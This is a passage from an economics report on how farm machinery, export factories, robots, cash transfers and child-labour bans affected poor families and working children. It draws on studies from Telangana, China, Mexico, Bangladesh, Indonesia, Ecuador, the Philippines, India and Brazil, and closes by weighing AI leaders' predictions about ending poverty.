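The women who transplanted rice had few alternatives. Only 2.5 per cent of the women surveyed worked outside their own village in the main growing season, whereas men often travelled for work. India's rural employment scheme offers manual jobs, but it pays half the median wage for transplanting, according to a World Bank blog post about the trial. Brownstone found no sign that the displaced women soon moved to other villages or other kinds of work.

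Women who transplanted every season also wanted more days on the employment scheme than they could get. Brownstone reports that the seeders raised this unmet demand by about two days a fortnight, but that increase is relative to other women, whose unmet demand appears to have fallen. The increase was about 0.8 of a day relative to regular transplanters in villages without the seeders. This fits the fall in wages, but it is weak evidence that many women were left looking for work.

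If the lost work was spread evenly, a woman's income from transplanting fell by about an eighth, because she had 7 per cent fewer days at a piece rate 6 per cent lower. Her household might still have gained if it also grew rice. More than half of the women who work as farm labourers in these districts come from families with land. Brownstone combined the trial's results with a national survey and estimated that roughly the poorest fifth of households lost overall, while those with the most land gained the most.

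The consequences for children could therefore differ within one village. A landowner's family has a higher income and perhaps less farm work, both of which make it easier to keep a child in school. A landless family has lost part of the mother's wage and gained nothing from the machine, so it may need a child's earnings more. The income channel works in opposite directions for these two families. Because small farmers in Telangana hire their neighbours, the wage mechanism in Basu and Van's model applies better there than on farms that rely only on family labour.

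No one has measured this effect on child labour. Brownstone collected no data on children's outcomes, so the claim that lower transplanting wages sent any of them to work is inferred from the loss of income. It is plausible, since Black tenant families in the American South seem to have sent children to work after poor cotton harvests. But transplanting lasts only part of the season, so losing an eighth of the income from it would mean losing a much smaller share of the family's yearly income.

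The opposite might also happen, because a mother who spends fewer days in the rice fields may do housework that her daughter used to do, and some labouring families own enough land to gain overall. In the Indian villages that Vos and Takeshima studied, which were not chosen to represent the country, only 9 per cent of children did any farm work in 2014, so even a large proportional change would affect few children.

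The drum seeder may change children's tasks as well as their mothers' wages. Women did the transplanting, so ending it would not directly free many children. But many farmers believe that drum seeding leaves more weeds, and weeds were the main reason farmers gave for abandoning it. Where children do the weeding, as they often do in Nigeria and Tanzania, a planting machine that leaves more weeds could give them more work. In Telangana, the women who transplanted also did the weeding, so they would regain some of their lost work if farmers chose to weed by hand.

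The seven-country study may overstate how much tractors reduce children's work, because labourers' families may lose out. Vos and Takeshima compared children in tractor-using families with children in other farming families, some of whom probably worked for wages on their neighbours' land. If tractors reduced those wages and the labourers' children had to work more, the gap between the two groups would be larger than the overall reduction in children's work in the village. The bias would be small where few farms use tractors or families hire little labour, but Vos and Takeshima cannot rule it out.

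Cheaper labour can also slow the spread of the machine. When the transplanting wage falls, farmers save less by avoiding transplanting, so fewer neighbours have reason to follow the first adopters. In the flooded counties of the Mississippi Delta, by contrast, planters bought more equipment after their workers left. In Brownstone's economic model, a public employment scheme that took on half of the displaced labour would reduce the fall in wages from 6.3 to 5.5 per cent and raise the use of seeders from 3.4 to 4.4 per cent. Protecting workers better would therefore increase mechanisation, although the model assumes that the public jobs produce nothing of value.

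The surveys in Telangana covered little more than a year, too short a time to show whether the women later found better work. Research from Brazil cited in the World Bank post links labour-saving farm technology to the growth of industry, which could eventually pay rural families more than farm work did. Women in Telangana would need to be able to reach such jobs. About half of those surveyed in villages without seeders said their husbands would let them work outside the village. In villages with seeders, the share was about 10 percentage points lower among women who did not transplant every season, and almost the same among those who did. Brownstone suggests that families who gained from the seeders could afford to keep women at home, while those who depended on transplanting wages could not.

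## Export factories and industrial robots in developing countries

Hundreds of millions of rural people in East Asia have moved from farm work to a job in a factory or a city, a move few of the women in Telangana could make. A factory that sells abroad can hire far more people than one that sells only to local customers, and many of its tasks need little training. Export factories have therefore become the best-known way for a poor country to grow richer, and China is the largest example.

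### Farms, factories and the state in China

China's current rural poverty line is worth $2.30 a day in 2011 prices. By that standard, nearly everyone in the countryside was poor in 1978, when the government began to open up the economy, and hardly anyone was in 2019. The official figures below come from Lugo, Niu and Yemtsov's *Rural Poverty Reduction and Economic Transformation in China* (2021).

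| Year | Rural people in poverty | Share of the rural population |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 770 million | 97.5% |
| 1990 | 658 million | 73.5% |
| 2000 | 462 million | 49.8% |
| 2010 | 166 million | 17.2% |
| 2013 | 82 million | 8.5% |
| 2019 | 6 million | 0.6% |

*Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China*, a joint report by the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre, uses the international poverty line of the time, $1.90 a day. By that measure, the number of extremely poor people in China fell by close to 800 million in 40 years, almost three quarters of the worldwide fall. The World Bank (2025) has since adopted a $3.00 line, and its *Poverty headcount ratio at $3.00 a day* series gives a rate of zero for China in 2022. But the World Bank also estimates that about a quarter of the population still lived on less than $6.85 a day in 2019, a line it considers typical of countries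 at China's income level.

The decline began on farms. From 1978 the government replaced collective farming by giving each household the use of its own plot, and gradually let farmers sell more of their crops on the market. Grain yields rose by 43 per cent in about six years. Lugo and colleagues used household surveys from 1988 to 2018 to estimate how much each source of income contributed to the fall in rural poverty. They replaced one part of income at a time, such as farm earnings, with its level in the next survey, and counted how many people crossed the poverty line.

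Between 1988 and 1995, rural poverty in these surveys fell by about 22 percentage points, and higher earnings per farm worker contributed most. Another 7 points came from families having fewer children, which raised the share of adults in each household. Work outside farming contributed more from the mid-1990s. After 2007, the main contributions were money that migrants sent home and, later, state pensions and other benefits.

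This method probably understates factories' contribution. If a daughter moves to a city factory for good and sends part of her wage home, the surveys count the money as a transfer instead of industrial earnings. Factories and other businesses in townships and villages employed 123 million people by 1992, up from 28 million in 1978. When people left the fields for these jobs, those who stayed had more land each, which would have raised earnings per farm worker. The number of poor people fell by about 30 million a year in the 2000s, the fastest decline, when non-farm work was already important. Lugo and colleagues call their method accounting and do not offer it as proof of cause.

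However, the poorest were not the first to get the new jobs. In 1988 a quarter of workers in the richest fifth of rural households were in industry or services, compared with less than a tenth in the poorer groups.

Estimates of the effect of state anti-poverty programmes vary widely. Lugo and colleagues cite three evaluations. One found a modest gain in income growth in the poor counties targeted from 1986 to 1992. Another estimated that the 1994–2000 programme raised rural incomes in its counties by about 38 per cent, and a third found that the much larger spending after 2011 had only a small effect on poverty. The joint report attributes most of the fall in poverty to economic growth, and considers the programmes particularly important once fewer than 10 per cent of rural people were poor. It also praises effective government, though one of the two institutions behind the report had an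 interest in reaching that conclusion.

Each percentage point of economic growth reduced poverty less in China than in Pakistan, Indonesia, Vietnam or Brazil. China's fall in poverty was exceptional because output per person grew by 8.4 per cent a year for four decades, so a country that builds factories but grows at half that rate should expect poverty to fall much more slowly.

### Leaving school for a factory job in Mexico

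A new factory can raise family income, which makes it easier to keep a child in school, but it also offers teenagers a wage. Atkin (2012), in *Endogenous Skill Acquisition and Export Manufacturing in Mexico*, studied which effect was stronger as Mexico opened to trade. Between 1986 and 2000, employment in the country's export industries grew from under 900,000 to over 2.7 million. Many of the new jobs were in maquiladoras, assembly plants that import parts and export almost everything they make. More than 80 per cent of workers in export industries had not finished high school.

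Atkin compared people from the same area who were born a few years apart. Comparing towns with and without factories would be misleading, because firms might build factories where people already leave school early. At 16, Mexicans have usually finished the ninth and last compulsory year of school and can take ordinary factory work. If students leave school for export jobs, those who turned 16 in a year when a factory opened should have less schooling than those who turned 16 shortly before or after. He tested this in 1,808 local labour markets using census records for 10 million people. To reduce the risk that the supply of school-leavers was driving factory hiring, he used only changes of 50 or more jobs at a single firm within a year, which are too large for one year's school-leavers to explain.

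For every 25 export jobs that arrived, about one student left school after grade 9 instead of completing grade 12. For example, a town with 10,000 people of working age has about 390 people aged 16. If 100 export jobs arrive, the estimate implies that these teenagers lose an average of about 0.03 years of schooling, or about 13 years in total. That is equivalent to about four students each leaving three years early.

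New jobs reduced schooling most when they arrived while students were 16. The 1990 census also shows 16-year-olds leaving school for export factories after job growth in the previous year, while job growth after the census was not linked to attendance. The effect came mainly from families whose parents did not work in export manufacturing, so it was not due to teenagers minding the house for parents with new factory jobs.

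The type of job affected schooling more than whether its products were exported. Schooling fell most when the new jobs required only nine years of school, paid well for the area, and arrived in places where many students were undecided about high school. In a smaller set of exporting firms, white-collar jobs were associated with more schooling. The students who left school do not seem to have gained in the long run. Atkin's imprecise estimates suggest that by 2000 they earned no more than they would have without the new jobs, and possibly less.

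At 16, a factory job counts as child labour only if it is hazardous or has very long hours. But the Mexican result shows that well-paid factory work can reduce schooling even when the factory obeys the minimum age. Teenagers' current wages rose by more than the value they expected from another three years of school.

### Staying at school for a factory job in Bangladesh

Bangladesh's garment industry grew from 40,000 workers in 1983 to about 4 million three decades later, most of them women. Heath and Mobarak (2015), in *Manufacturing growth and the lives of Bangladeshi women*, surveyed 1,395 households in 60 villages outside Dhaka. In each of the 44 villages within commuting distance of garment factories, a local person gave the year when residents first worked in one. Parents reported when each of their children had started and left school.

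Heath and Mobarak used these histories to make a triple comparison like Moehling's for American laws. They compared villages near factories with those farther away, the years before garment work arrived with the years after, and girls with their brothers. The factories changed women's prospects more than men's, so a new road or school that helped all children should not explain a gain among girls alone.

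After garment work arrived, an eight-year-old girl was 13 percentage points more likely to be in school than a similar girl in a village without factories nearby. The gain shrank from about age 11, and enrolment fell slightly among girls aged 17 and 18. Girls also married later. In an average year, a girl with typical exposure to the industry was 28 per cent less likely to marry than one in a village without it.

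The likely reason is that parents saw a better future for an educated daughter. Some factories tested applicants in English or arithmetic, and managers preferred workers who could keep records and follow a written pattern. Each extra year of schooling was associated with 3.7 per cent higher pay. The effect was larger in families where neither the mother nor an older sister worked. This suggests that the prospect of better jobs for educated daughters mattered more than the money mothers and older sisters brought home, though fathers and brothers also got garment jobs, and families with working mothers may have differed in other ways.

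The size of the gain is less certain. Heath and Mobarak estimate that factories narrowed the gap in schooling between girls and their brothers by 1.5 years, but that sample includes children who were still at school. Among those born by 1995, most of whom had probably finished school, the figure is 0.9 years. They also calculate that garment jobs raised girls' enrolment by 38.6 percentage points near the factories and by nearly 15 points nationally. But their estimates for girls of all ages combined are about 6 points or less, so the national figure is much too high to rely on.

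They found no sign that a government stipend for girls in secondary school had raised enrolment. The stipend was at most $1.50 a month, so the result is weak evidence about larger payments.

In both countries, the factories' effect depended on a child's age. An eight-year-old girl in Bangladesh was too young for a garment job but could prepare for one, while a 16-year-old in Mexico could start work at once. Atkin also found that export jobs were associated with more schooling for children who were between 7 and 11 when the jobs arrived. Much of the remaining difference between the countries is probably due to how much skill the jobs required compared with what local people already had. Garment workers in the Bangladeshi survey had six years of education on average, nearly twice as much as people in villages without factories. In Mexico, export workers had less schooling than other workers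 in formal jobs.

The Bangladeshi result also depended on factories turning young children away. Few 12-year-olds worked in them, largely because American and European retailers feared bad publicity. British cotton mills, by contrast, had offered children simple jobs from the age of eight, so a mill near home gave parents a reason to end a child's full-time schooling early. Export factories can also be dangerous for adults. A building collapse in Bangladesh in April 2013 killed 1,127 people.

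### Robots in Chinese cities

Industrial robots could change this pattern by doing the simple tasks that export factories hire people to do. China had about 340,000 industrial robots in 2016, more than any other country. In *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2023) followed Chinese families as robots spread. They measured each city's exposure to robots by combining its earlier mix of industries with the growth in robots in each industry. A city that had long specialised in cars, for example, would count as highly exposed because carmakers bought many robots.

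Where exposure was one standard deviation (the typical spread between places) higher, people were 6 percentage points less likely to have a job. Hourly pay was 9 per cent lower, but people worked 14 per cent longer, so their yearly income did not clearly change. Low-skilled men and older workers lost most. More older people retired early, and more young people took training courses.

The families then borrowed about 10 per cent more, and their spending and savings did not fall measurably. Parents spent 10 per cent more time on their children's education and invested more in after-school classes. They seem to have relied on credit to get by, and to have concluded that their children would need more education to compete with machines.

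Families without credit could not respond in this way, and a child who is already working may have no after-school class to attend. The Chinese results also concern education and don't show whether any children took jobs. In the robot studies discussed here, any effect on child labour has to be inferred from changes in adults' work and children's schooling.

### Job gains in Indonesia and a lower share for labour

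Calì and Presidente, in *This is the impact robots will have on developing economies*, found the opposite effect on jobs in Indonesia, where the number of robots grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2015 from a very low level. They compared districts by the robots their industries imported. Factories may buy robots because business is already good, so Calì and Presidente used the spread of robots in the same industries in rich countries to predict where Indonesian factories would adopt them.

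In Indonesia, one more robot for every 1,000 workers went with 31 percentage points more growth in a district's manufacturing employment. Taken literally, this means about 310 extra jobs per robot, which is hard to believe. Within individual plants, the same increase in robots raised employment by 1 per cent, or ten jobs per robot, which is more plausible. Productivity in those plants also rose by 7 per cent, and the cost of producing an extra unit fell by 10 per cent. Hiring by suppliers may explain some of the difference between the two job estimates, but industries such as carmaking may also have been growing for reasons unrelated to robots.

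Calì and Presidente explain the gains by the order in which firms automate. The first robots take over routine tasks that people do relatively badly. This cuts costs a lot, so the firm can sell more and hire people for other tasks. Later robots take over tasks that people do well, so the firm saves less but still cuts jobs. In line with this, the employment gain faded in the Indonesian plants most exposed to robots. Across 61 economies, robots were associated with fewer manufacturing jobs in rich countries and more in poorer ones. The Chinese losses fit the same explanation if those cities were further along in automation.

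Workers may receive little of the gain even when jobs increase. In *Diffusion of Industrial Robotics and Inclusive Growth*, Fu, Bao and colleagues compared 74 economies, 29 of them developing, between 2004 and 2016. In the developing economies, more robots were associated with a lower labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, but this result was statistically clear only when they used the previous year's number of robots. More robots were also associated with higher income inequality, but not with a clear change in total employment or productivity.

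Workers with a basic or intermediate education were more likely to have jobs where there were more robots. The effect was small, although the paper describes it as large and interprets one estimate as a 1.2 per cent rise in employment for every 1 per cent increase in robots. The calculation uses the logarithm of the robot stock, so even doubling the number of robots would go with a rise in employment of less than one percentage point.

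Fu and colleagues use variation in robot adoption that is less independent of local conditions than the Indonesian study's, so their results are weaker evidence of causation. But a lower labour share would matter for child labour, because in Basu and Van's model higher profits take children out of work only if their families receive some of the money.

### Is the factory road closing?

Robots could also harm countries that use very few of them. The economist Dani Rodrik argues that manufacturing employment in many developing countries now peaks at a lower share of the workforce, and at lower incomes, than it did in countries that industrialised first. He calls this premature deindustrialisation. If it continues, a country that is still mostly rural may never get the factory jobs that helped China.

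In an invented example, the labour in a jacket costs $10 in a rich country and $2 in a poor one, and shipping it from there adds $3. The poor country's factory is $5 cheaper and gets the order. If a robot cuts the rich country's cost to $4, including the machine, making the jacket at home becomes $1 cheaper than importing it. The poor country might win back the order by installing the same robot, but its factory would then employ fewer people. A 2016 estimate cited by Giuntella and colleagues put about two thirds of jobs in developing countries at risk of automation. The estimate is an unreliable guide to how many jobs will be lost, since employers have less reason to buy a machine where labour is cheap. Low wages kept linen weavers in Ulster working by hand long after the power loom had spread in England.

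The Indonesian results are evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that robots are returning production to rich countries on a large scale. Calì and Presidente used robot adoption in rich countries to predict local adoption, so their finding implies that employment grew more in the districts whose industries were automating fastest abroad. If production had been returning to rich countries on a large scale, those districts should have lost jobs. They also report that Indonesia's textile industry used no robots throughout the period. Heath and Mobarak note that European and American clothing buyers surveyed by a consultancy in 2011 planned to leave China because of rising wages and labour shortages, with Bangladesh as the next destination.

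However, Calì and Presidente list Mexico and China among the countries where earlier research had found job losses from automation. Their own data end in 2015, when robots had barely affected the garment industry. A robot that could sew as cheaply as a Bangladeshi worker would threaten that industry. Countries might export services such as call-centre work instead, but AI could do much of that work too.

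Most child labourers today work on family farms, so few would lose a job to a factory robot. But they could lose the prospect of factory work, a prospect that kept girls at school in Bangladesh. Factories in poorer countries might also try to compete with robots by cutting wages, as Pittsburgh's makers of hand-made bottles did by relying more on boys. Foreign retailers' fear of bad publicity would discourage exporters from hiring children, but it would have little effect on workshops that sell only locally.

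## Cash transfers and child labour bans in developing countries

A government can forbid employers to hire children, or pay parents to keep them at school, even where foreign retailers have no influence. Several governments have done one or the other while farm and factory machinery stayed much the same. Researchers have used these policies to measure the effects of income support and laws without new technology.

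### Paying for school attendance in Mexico

Cash transfers are regular payments to poor households, with or without conditions. Mexico began one of the best-known programmes, Progresa, in 1997. It paid mothers in poor rural families a grant for each child enrolled between the third year of primary school and the third year of secondary school, plus a fixed sum for food. A child who missed more than 15 per cent of school days in a month without good reason lost that month's grant. By late 1999 the grants ranged from 80 pesos a month (about $8) in the third year of primary school to 305 pesos for a girl in the third year of secondary school. They rose with each grade because older children could earn more by working. On average, the payments added 22 per cent to a family's income.

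Skoufias and Parker (2001), in *Conditional Cash Transfers and Their Impact on Child Work and Schooling*, compared 320 randomly chosen villages that received Progresa's cash transfers early with 186 that had to wait. Before the programme, 38 per cent of boys aged 12 to 17 worked. Progresa lowered that share by 3 to 5 percentage points, although the effect was clearly distinguishable from chance in only the last of three surveys. Among girls of the same age, the share fell by 1 to 2 points from 13 per cent. The programme had no clear effect on 16- and 17-year-olds.

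School attendance rose by more than child labour fell. Boys' attendance at these ages rose by up to a tenth and girls' by up to a fifth, so most of the extra schoolgirls had probably been doing housework, or nothing that the survey counted as work. In a Bangladeshi programme that gave rice to families with children at school, the fall in child labour accounted for only a quarter of the increase in boys' enrolment.

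According to *Revisiting the impact of Oportunidades on children's activity and schooling in Mexico* (2014), the early evidence on Progresa, later called Oportunidades, shows little discernible effect on rural child labour. That understates the results for boys aged 12 and 13, whose work had fallen by about a fifth by the end of 1999. It is more accurate for paid work alone, which fell by only about 1 percentage point among children aged 10 to 14 in a later analysis of the same trial.

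### A lottery in Ecuador

Ecuador's cash transfer, the Bono de Desarrollo Humano, had no conditions. From 2003 it offered mothers in the poorest two fifths of families $15 a month, about 7 per cent of the family's spending. Edmonds and Schady (2009), in *Poverty Alleviation and Child Labor*, studied four highland provinces where a lottery decided which families could receive the transfer. They followed 2,153 children aged 10 and over from the summer of 2003 to early 2005.

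In the lottery, 39 per cent of the losing families got the money anyway, and about a third of the winners never collected it. After allowing for other differences between families, Edmonds and Schady found that winning raised the chance of being paid by only 32 percentage points. Winners' children were 2.2 points less likely than losers' children to have a paid job outside the home. Dividing 2.2 by 0.32 gives the effect of receiving the money, a fall of about 7 points. Among the losers' children, 17 per cent had such a job.

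A child with a paid job typically earned $80 a month, more than five times the transfer, so a family that kept a child out of work gave up more than it received. Among families with children who were at school and not yet in paid work, the estimates imply that families lost an average of about $17 a month in forgone wages, $2 more than the transfer. Their measured household spending fell by almost exactly $2. The margin of error was far larger than that, so the match is partly luck, but there is no sign that these families spent more than before. The transfer reduced child labour without measurably reducing poverty, at least when poverty is measured by spending.

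This is good evidence for the luxury axiom in Basu and Van's model, the assumption that parents send a child to work only when they cannot manage without the wage. If parents had simply compared $15 with $80, the transfer would have changed nothing. The effect was also strongest among the poorest families, as the axiom implies. But it appeared only in families with one school-age child. The estimate for those families is so large that it implies the transfer ended all paid work among their children, so its exact size is doubtful.

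The lottery could not test the other half of the model, in which adult pay rises once children stop working. Each parish had about 26,500 people but only about 14 children in the winning families studied, too few to affect local wages. A publicity campaign that urged parents to invest in their children may also have contributed to the fall in children's paid work. About a quarter of families wrongly believed they had to send their children to school to keep the money, but paid work fell about as much among children in the other families.

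### When the grant fell short in the Philippines

The Philippine government modelled its Pantawid programme on Progresa. In 2008 officials and the World Bank randomly divided 130 very poor villages into two equal groups, and eligible families in one group began to receive money the following April. *Child Schooling and Child Work in the Presence of a Partial Education Subsidy* (De Hoop, Friedman and colleagues, 2017) uses a survey from late 2011 that covered 1,264 eligible children aged 10 to 14.

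The programme raised school attendance by 4 percentage points, from 89 per cent, and the share of children doing paid work outside the home by 5 points, from 12 per cent. Unpaid work for the family did not clearly change. The main change was that some children who would otherwise have neither attended school nor worked now did both.

| | Mexico, ages 10–14 | Ecuador, ages 10 and over | Philippines, ages 10–14 |
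|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment | 22% of family income | 7% of family spending | about 12% of family income |
| School attendance required | 85% of days | none | 85% of days |
| Schooling | up 6 points | up | up 4 points |
| Paid work | down 1 point | down 7 points | up 5 points |

De Hoop and colleagues favour the explanation that the grant did not cover the cost of school. Families received about $55 a year for each child in primary school, while fees, uniforms, transport and other expenses came to $86. For children who enrolled only because of the programme, the cost may have been as high as $195. These children seem to have earned about $75 a year, enough to cover a large part of the gap.

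One difficulty with this account is that families also received a health grant of about $115 a year, which could have covered the average shortfall for three children. Parents may have spent it on health and food, as the government intended, or divided it among several children. Children with no siblings enrolled were more likely to be at school without working, which fits the second possibility. De Hoop and colleagues found no evidence that other causes, such as new family businesses, changes in adult work or higher local wages, explained the increase. Their case is persuasive but circumstantial, because the trial did not vary the size of the grant.

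The result is hard to reconcile with the luxury axiom, because these families had been managing without a child's wage and extra income led some of them to seek one. The axiom holds only if the amount a family thinks it needs includes the cost of school once schooling becomes a realistic option.

### School costs, working hours and farms

School costs and the kind of work available help explain the contrast between Ecuador and the Philippines. In Ecuador, moving from primary to secondary school raised the average cost of a child's schooling from $126 to $193 a year. The transfer was $180 a year, well over the increase. Paid jobs usually took 40 hours a week, so a child could not easily earn the difference after class, and only one in five children with a paid job was enrolled in school. If a family was slightly short of the money for school, the child might therefore leave for a full-time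 job, and a modest payment could prevent that.

The same arithmetic may explain why paid work did not fall in families with several school-age children. Ecuador paid families the same $15 regardless of how many children they had, so the money covered nearly all the cost of secondary school for one child but less than half the cost for two.

Filipino children could fit work around school more easily. Those who worked did so about 30 days a year, so a family could accept the grant, enrol the child and cover the rest of the cost with the child's occasional jobs. Edmonds and Schady had warned that a transfer might do little to reduce child labour where children could work flexible hours. De Hoop and colleagues calculate that raising the Philippine grant to cover the full cost of school would have added between a tenth and four fifths to the programme's budget, which was $1.3 billion in 2015.

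Transfers appear to reduce work on family farms less than they reduce paid work. In the published version of the Ecuador study, Edmonds and Schady (2012) report that paid work fell by 78 per cent among children who were at school when the payments began, while unpaid work in the family's farm or business fell by 32 per cent. Children can often combine farm work with school, and in Ecuador 61 per cent of the children who did unpaid work for their families were enrolled. Even if a payment of $15 a month covers a school uniform, it is not always enough to hire someone to do the child's weeding or herding.

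Cash transfers can also create work for children if parents spend the money on animals or a small business. A family that buys goats needs someone to mind them, much as Tanzanian children did more livestock work after their parents began to use tractors. Some Progresa families invested part of their grants in productive activities, yet their children did less paid work overall. Progresa's grants were much larger, at up to two thirds of what a child could earn full time, and were paid only if the child attended school.

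### India's ban of 1986

India's Child Labour (Prohibition and Regulation) Act of 1986 banned employers from hiring children under 14 in listed trades, including match manufacturing, construction, garment production and the rolling of cheap cigarettes called beedis. Employers who broke the law faced up to a year in prison and a fine of up to 20,000 rupees. The Act largely exempted farming and allowed children to work in their own family's business.

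Enforcement was weak. Inspectors had a reputation for taking bribes, and in 1994 a newspaper reported that a false age certificate cost 100 rupees. Figures for the first years are scarce, but between 2002 and 2008 inspectors found about 163,000 violations, which led to only about 8,700 convictions.

A law like this can increase child labour by lowering the wages employers pay children. Suppose a family needs 100 rupees a week and the parents earn 80. A child earns 20, so one child works. After the ban, employers still hire children but pay them only 12, to cover the risk of a fine or a bribe. The family now has 92 rupees, so the parents send a second child to work, which brings the total to 104. The partial ban worked through earlier raised adult pay because inspectors took some children out of work, but here they remove hardly any, so the ban just lowers children's wages.

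Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2015), in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation*, tested this with national surveys from before and after the Act. Work by children under 14 rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to work by older children. Fewer children of all ages were working after the Act, so this means the law slowed the decline among under-14s. But older children might have been leaving work faster for some other reason, such as the spread of secondary schools.

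A second test avoids that problem by comparing children of the same age. If the ban cut the wages of under-14s, it should have hurt a family with children aged 10 and 12 more than a family with children aged 10 and 15, because the 15-year-old could still work legally. Children aged 10 to 13 with a sibling under 14 became 0.9 percentage points more likely to work, an increase of about 8 per cent on the rate before the ban. The increase was larger in poor families, in states where the banned trades employed more people, and where inspections were more likely.

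Children's wages also fell relative to adults', as the theory predicts. However, the average could have fallen without any child taking a pay cut if the most productive children stopped working. Bharadwaj and colleagues first concluded that the ban had made families worse off. The version published in 2020, *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation*, reports no meaningful change in assets or calorie intake, and a fall in school attendance only among younger children. The harm to children's schooling is therefore better established than the harm to family living standards.

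The Indian Act had little chance of moving the economy to the better of Basu and Van's two outcomes. It did not cover the farms where many children worked, and employers elsewhere were rarely punished, so it could not make labour scarce enough to raise adult pay.

### Higher minimum ages in Mexico and Brazil

In June 2014, Mexico raised its minimum working age from 14 to 15 through a constitutional amendment that set no penalties. A labour law passed a year later made employers liable to one to four years in prison and heavy fines, and restricted the employment of 15- to 17-year-olds. Over the next two years, federal inspectors made 245,000 visits and found children under 15 at work in 7,748 cases.

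Kozhaya and Martínez-Flores (2025), in *Child Labor Bans, Employment, and School Attendance*, used a difference-in-differences design for each law. For the second law, they compared children born later in 2000, who were still 14 when it took effect, with those born earlier that year, who had already turned 15. They did the same for an imaginary law in 2013 to check that the method did not produce effects where none existed. The estimates below are in percentage points and come from *Effect of the Child Labor Ban*, the main comparison in the published paper. The standard errors in brackets measure uncertainty, and an estimate less than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

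| Law | School enrolment | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary law, 2013 | +1.0 (0.7) | −0.1 (0.6) |
| New age without penalties, 2014 | +1.9 (0.7) | −0.4 (0.4) |
| New age with penalties, 2015 | +2.2 (0.4) | −1.2 (0.5) |

After the 2015 law, the rate of child work fell by 1.2 points, or about 16 per cent. Kozhaya and Martínez-Flores conclude that a higher minimum age works only with penalties and further rules. This is plausible, but the two estimates for work differ by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Penalties alone cannot explain why Mexico did better than India, because employers could also be imprisoned under India's Act. Mexico's law covered every industry, so children had fewer legal jobs to move to, and far fewer Mexican families depended on a child's wage.

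The reduction came from paid jobs in manufacturing and services, mostly in towns, where inspectors were more active. Children's farm work and unpaid work did not fall. In the 2022 working paper, Kozhaya and Martínez-Flores also found that girls responded more than boys, probably because three quarters of working girls had service jobs while many boys worked on farms. They estimate that about 25,000 teenagers stopped working. That is too few to have raised adult wages across the country, so Mexico is not an example of a ban moving an economy from one outcome to the other.

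The same law barred everyone under 18 from paid farm work. According to the Wilson Center's *The New Minimum Working Age for Agricultural Labor in Mexico*, farms that grew for export complied, but farms that sold within Mexico did not. In 2022 the government relaxed the rule to let 15- to 17-year-olds do some kinds of paid farm work.

Brazil raised its minimum working age from 14 to 16 in 1998. Researchers have compared children born just before and just after the cut-off, with results that seem to conflict. *Minimum Age Regulation and Child Labor* (Bargain and Boutin, 2021) found no sizeable overall effect on child labour in the short run, but signs of a fall in areas with many inspections. *The Short- and Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban* (Piza, Souza and colleagues, 2024) found that paid work fell by 35 per cent among boys in towns, who made up half of all children in paid work.

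Both can be right, because an earlier version of the second study (2022) also found no effect on the affected children as a whole. A result for one group is weaker evidence than a result for everyone, since a researcher who examines enough groups will find an effect in one of them by chance. But urban boys in paid jobs are the children a minimum-age law is most likely to reach, and American laws also had their clearest effects in cities. Most of the fall was in informal jobs, which counts against the fear, raised in a World Bank blog post, that a law enforced only among registered employers will push children into informal work.

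Some bans have been more successful than others. Edmonds and Shrestha, in a study of 59 low-income countries cited by Kozhaya and Martínez-Flores, found that minimum-age laws did not affect how children spent their time. Publicity may sometimes matter as much as inspection. Bolivia gave working children legal recognition and protection instead of simply banning their work. Researchers writing for VoxDev conclude from its experience that greater public scrutiny can change behaviour in informal jobs even where enforcement is poor.

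### Do the effects last?

Cash transfers seem to reduce child labour mainly by delaying a child's first job. In Ecuador, paid work fell among children who were still at school when the money arrived, but not among those who had already left school or taken a paid job. So $15 a month may keep a 12-year-old in school, but it is unlikely to bring back a 15-year-old who already works full-time.

The benefits of extra schooling can outlast the grants. Parker and Vogl, in *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Improve Economic Outcomes in the Next Generation?*, compared Mexicans young enough to benefit from Progresa with slightly older people, both in places the programme reached early and in places it reached late. Women exposed to it as children had more education, did better in the labour market and lived in better-off households. The effects for men were smaller and hard to separate from a general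 tendency for poorer areas to catch up.

A Cambodian scholarship for girls in middle school had less lasting benefit. Araujo, Bosch and Schady (2016) cite research which found that it added 0.6 years of schooling but had not improved the girls' test scores, employment or earnings three years after it ended. Three years may be too short to judge, and Progresa supported children for longer and also paid for health care and food. Still, the Cambodian result suggests that an extra year in class does not always raise a child out of poverty.

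The effects of the better-enforced bans also lasted beyond the legal working age. In Brazil, the boys affected were still less likely to work after 16. In Mexico, the 14-year-olds whom the 2015 law kept out of work all turned 15 within about six months, yet at 18 they were still less likely than the slightly older group to be working full time, or to have a job and be out of school. This may be because Mexicans finish lower secondary school at about 15. A teenager who could not take a job that summer had more reason to enrol in upper secondary school, and many who enrolled may have stayed.

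## Artificial intelligence, poor families and working children

Grants and bans depend on a government with money to spend and officials who do their jobs. Some AI industry leaders expect AI to make such programmes much less necessary by producing so much that everyone can live well. Unlike the Owens bottle machine and the cotton picker, which did physical work, today's AI mostly does mental work. Few working children write or calculate for a living, so AI is more likely to affect them through school or their parents' earnings than by doing their tasks.

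### Predictions of an end to poverty

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, told an investment forum in November 2025 that AI and humanoid robots "will actually eliminate poverty", according to Gizmodo. At Davos in January 2026, in a conversation published by the World Economic Forum, he reasoned that a robot economy's output is the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots, and said he expects robots to outnumber people. Asked whether the gains would be broad or narrow, he said that AI companies will seek as many customers as they can and that the cost of AI is plummeting. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* that after a White House meeting on AI in September 2026, Musk again called an age of abundance the most likely outcome and predicted a "universal high income".

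Musk's multiplication estimates total output without showing who would receive it. His answer about customers covers people who can pay, or who can use something nearly free. He plans to sell the robots, and a free chatbot helps a family on $2 a day only if it raises their harvest, their pay or their children's learning.

In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he was "hopeful, though not confident" that AI could bring unprecedented growth to poor countries. His main reason for hope was that some countries have already gone from poor to rich, and that intelligence helps with the decisions involved, so AI could probably make them better than people do now. His doubts were about corruption, weak institutions and the many ways people constrain an economy.

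Amodei puts output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. If the region's output per person grew by 8.4 per cent a year, as China's did over its best four decades, it would reach today's American level in about 45 years. At 15 per cent a year, it would take 26 years.

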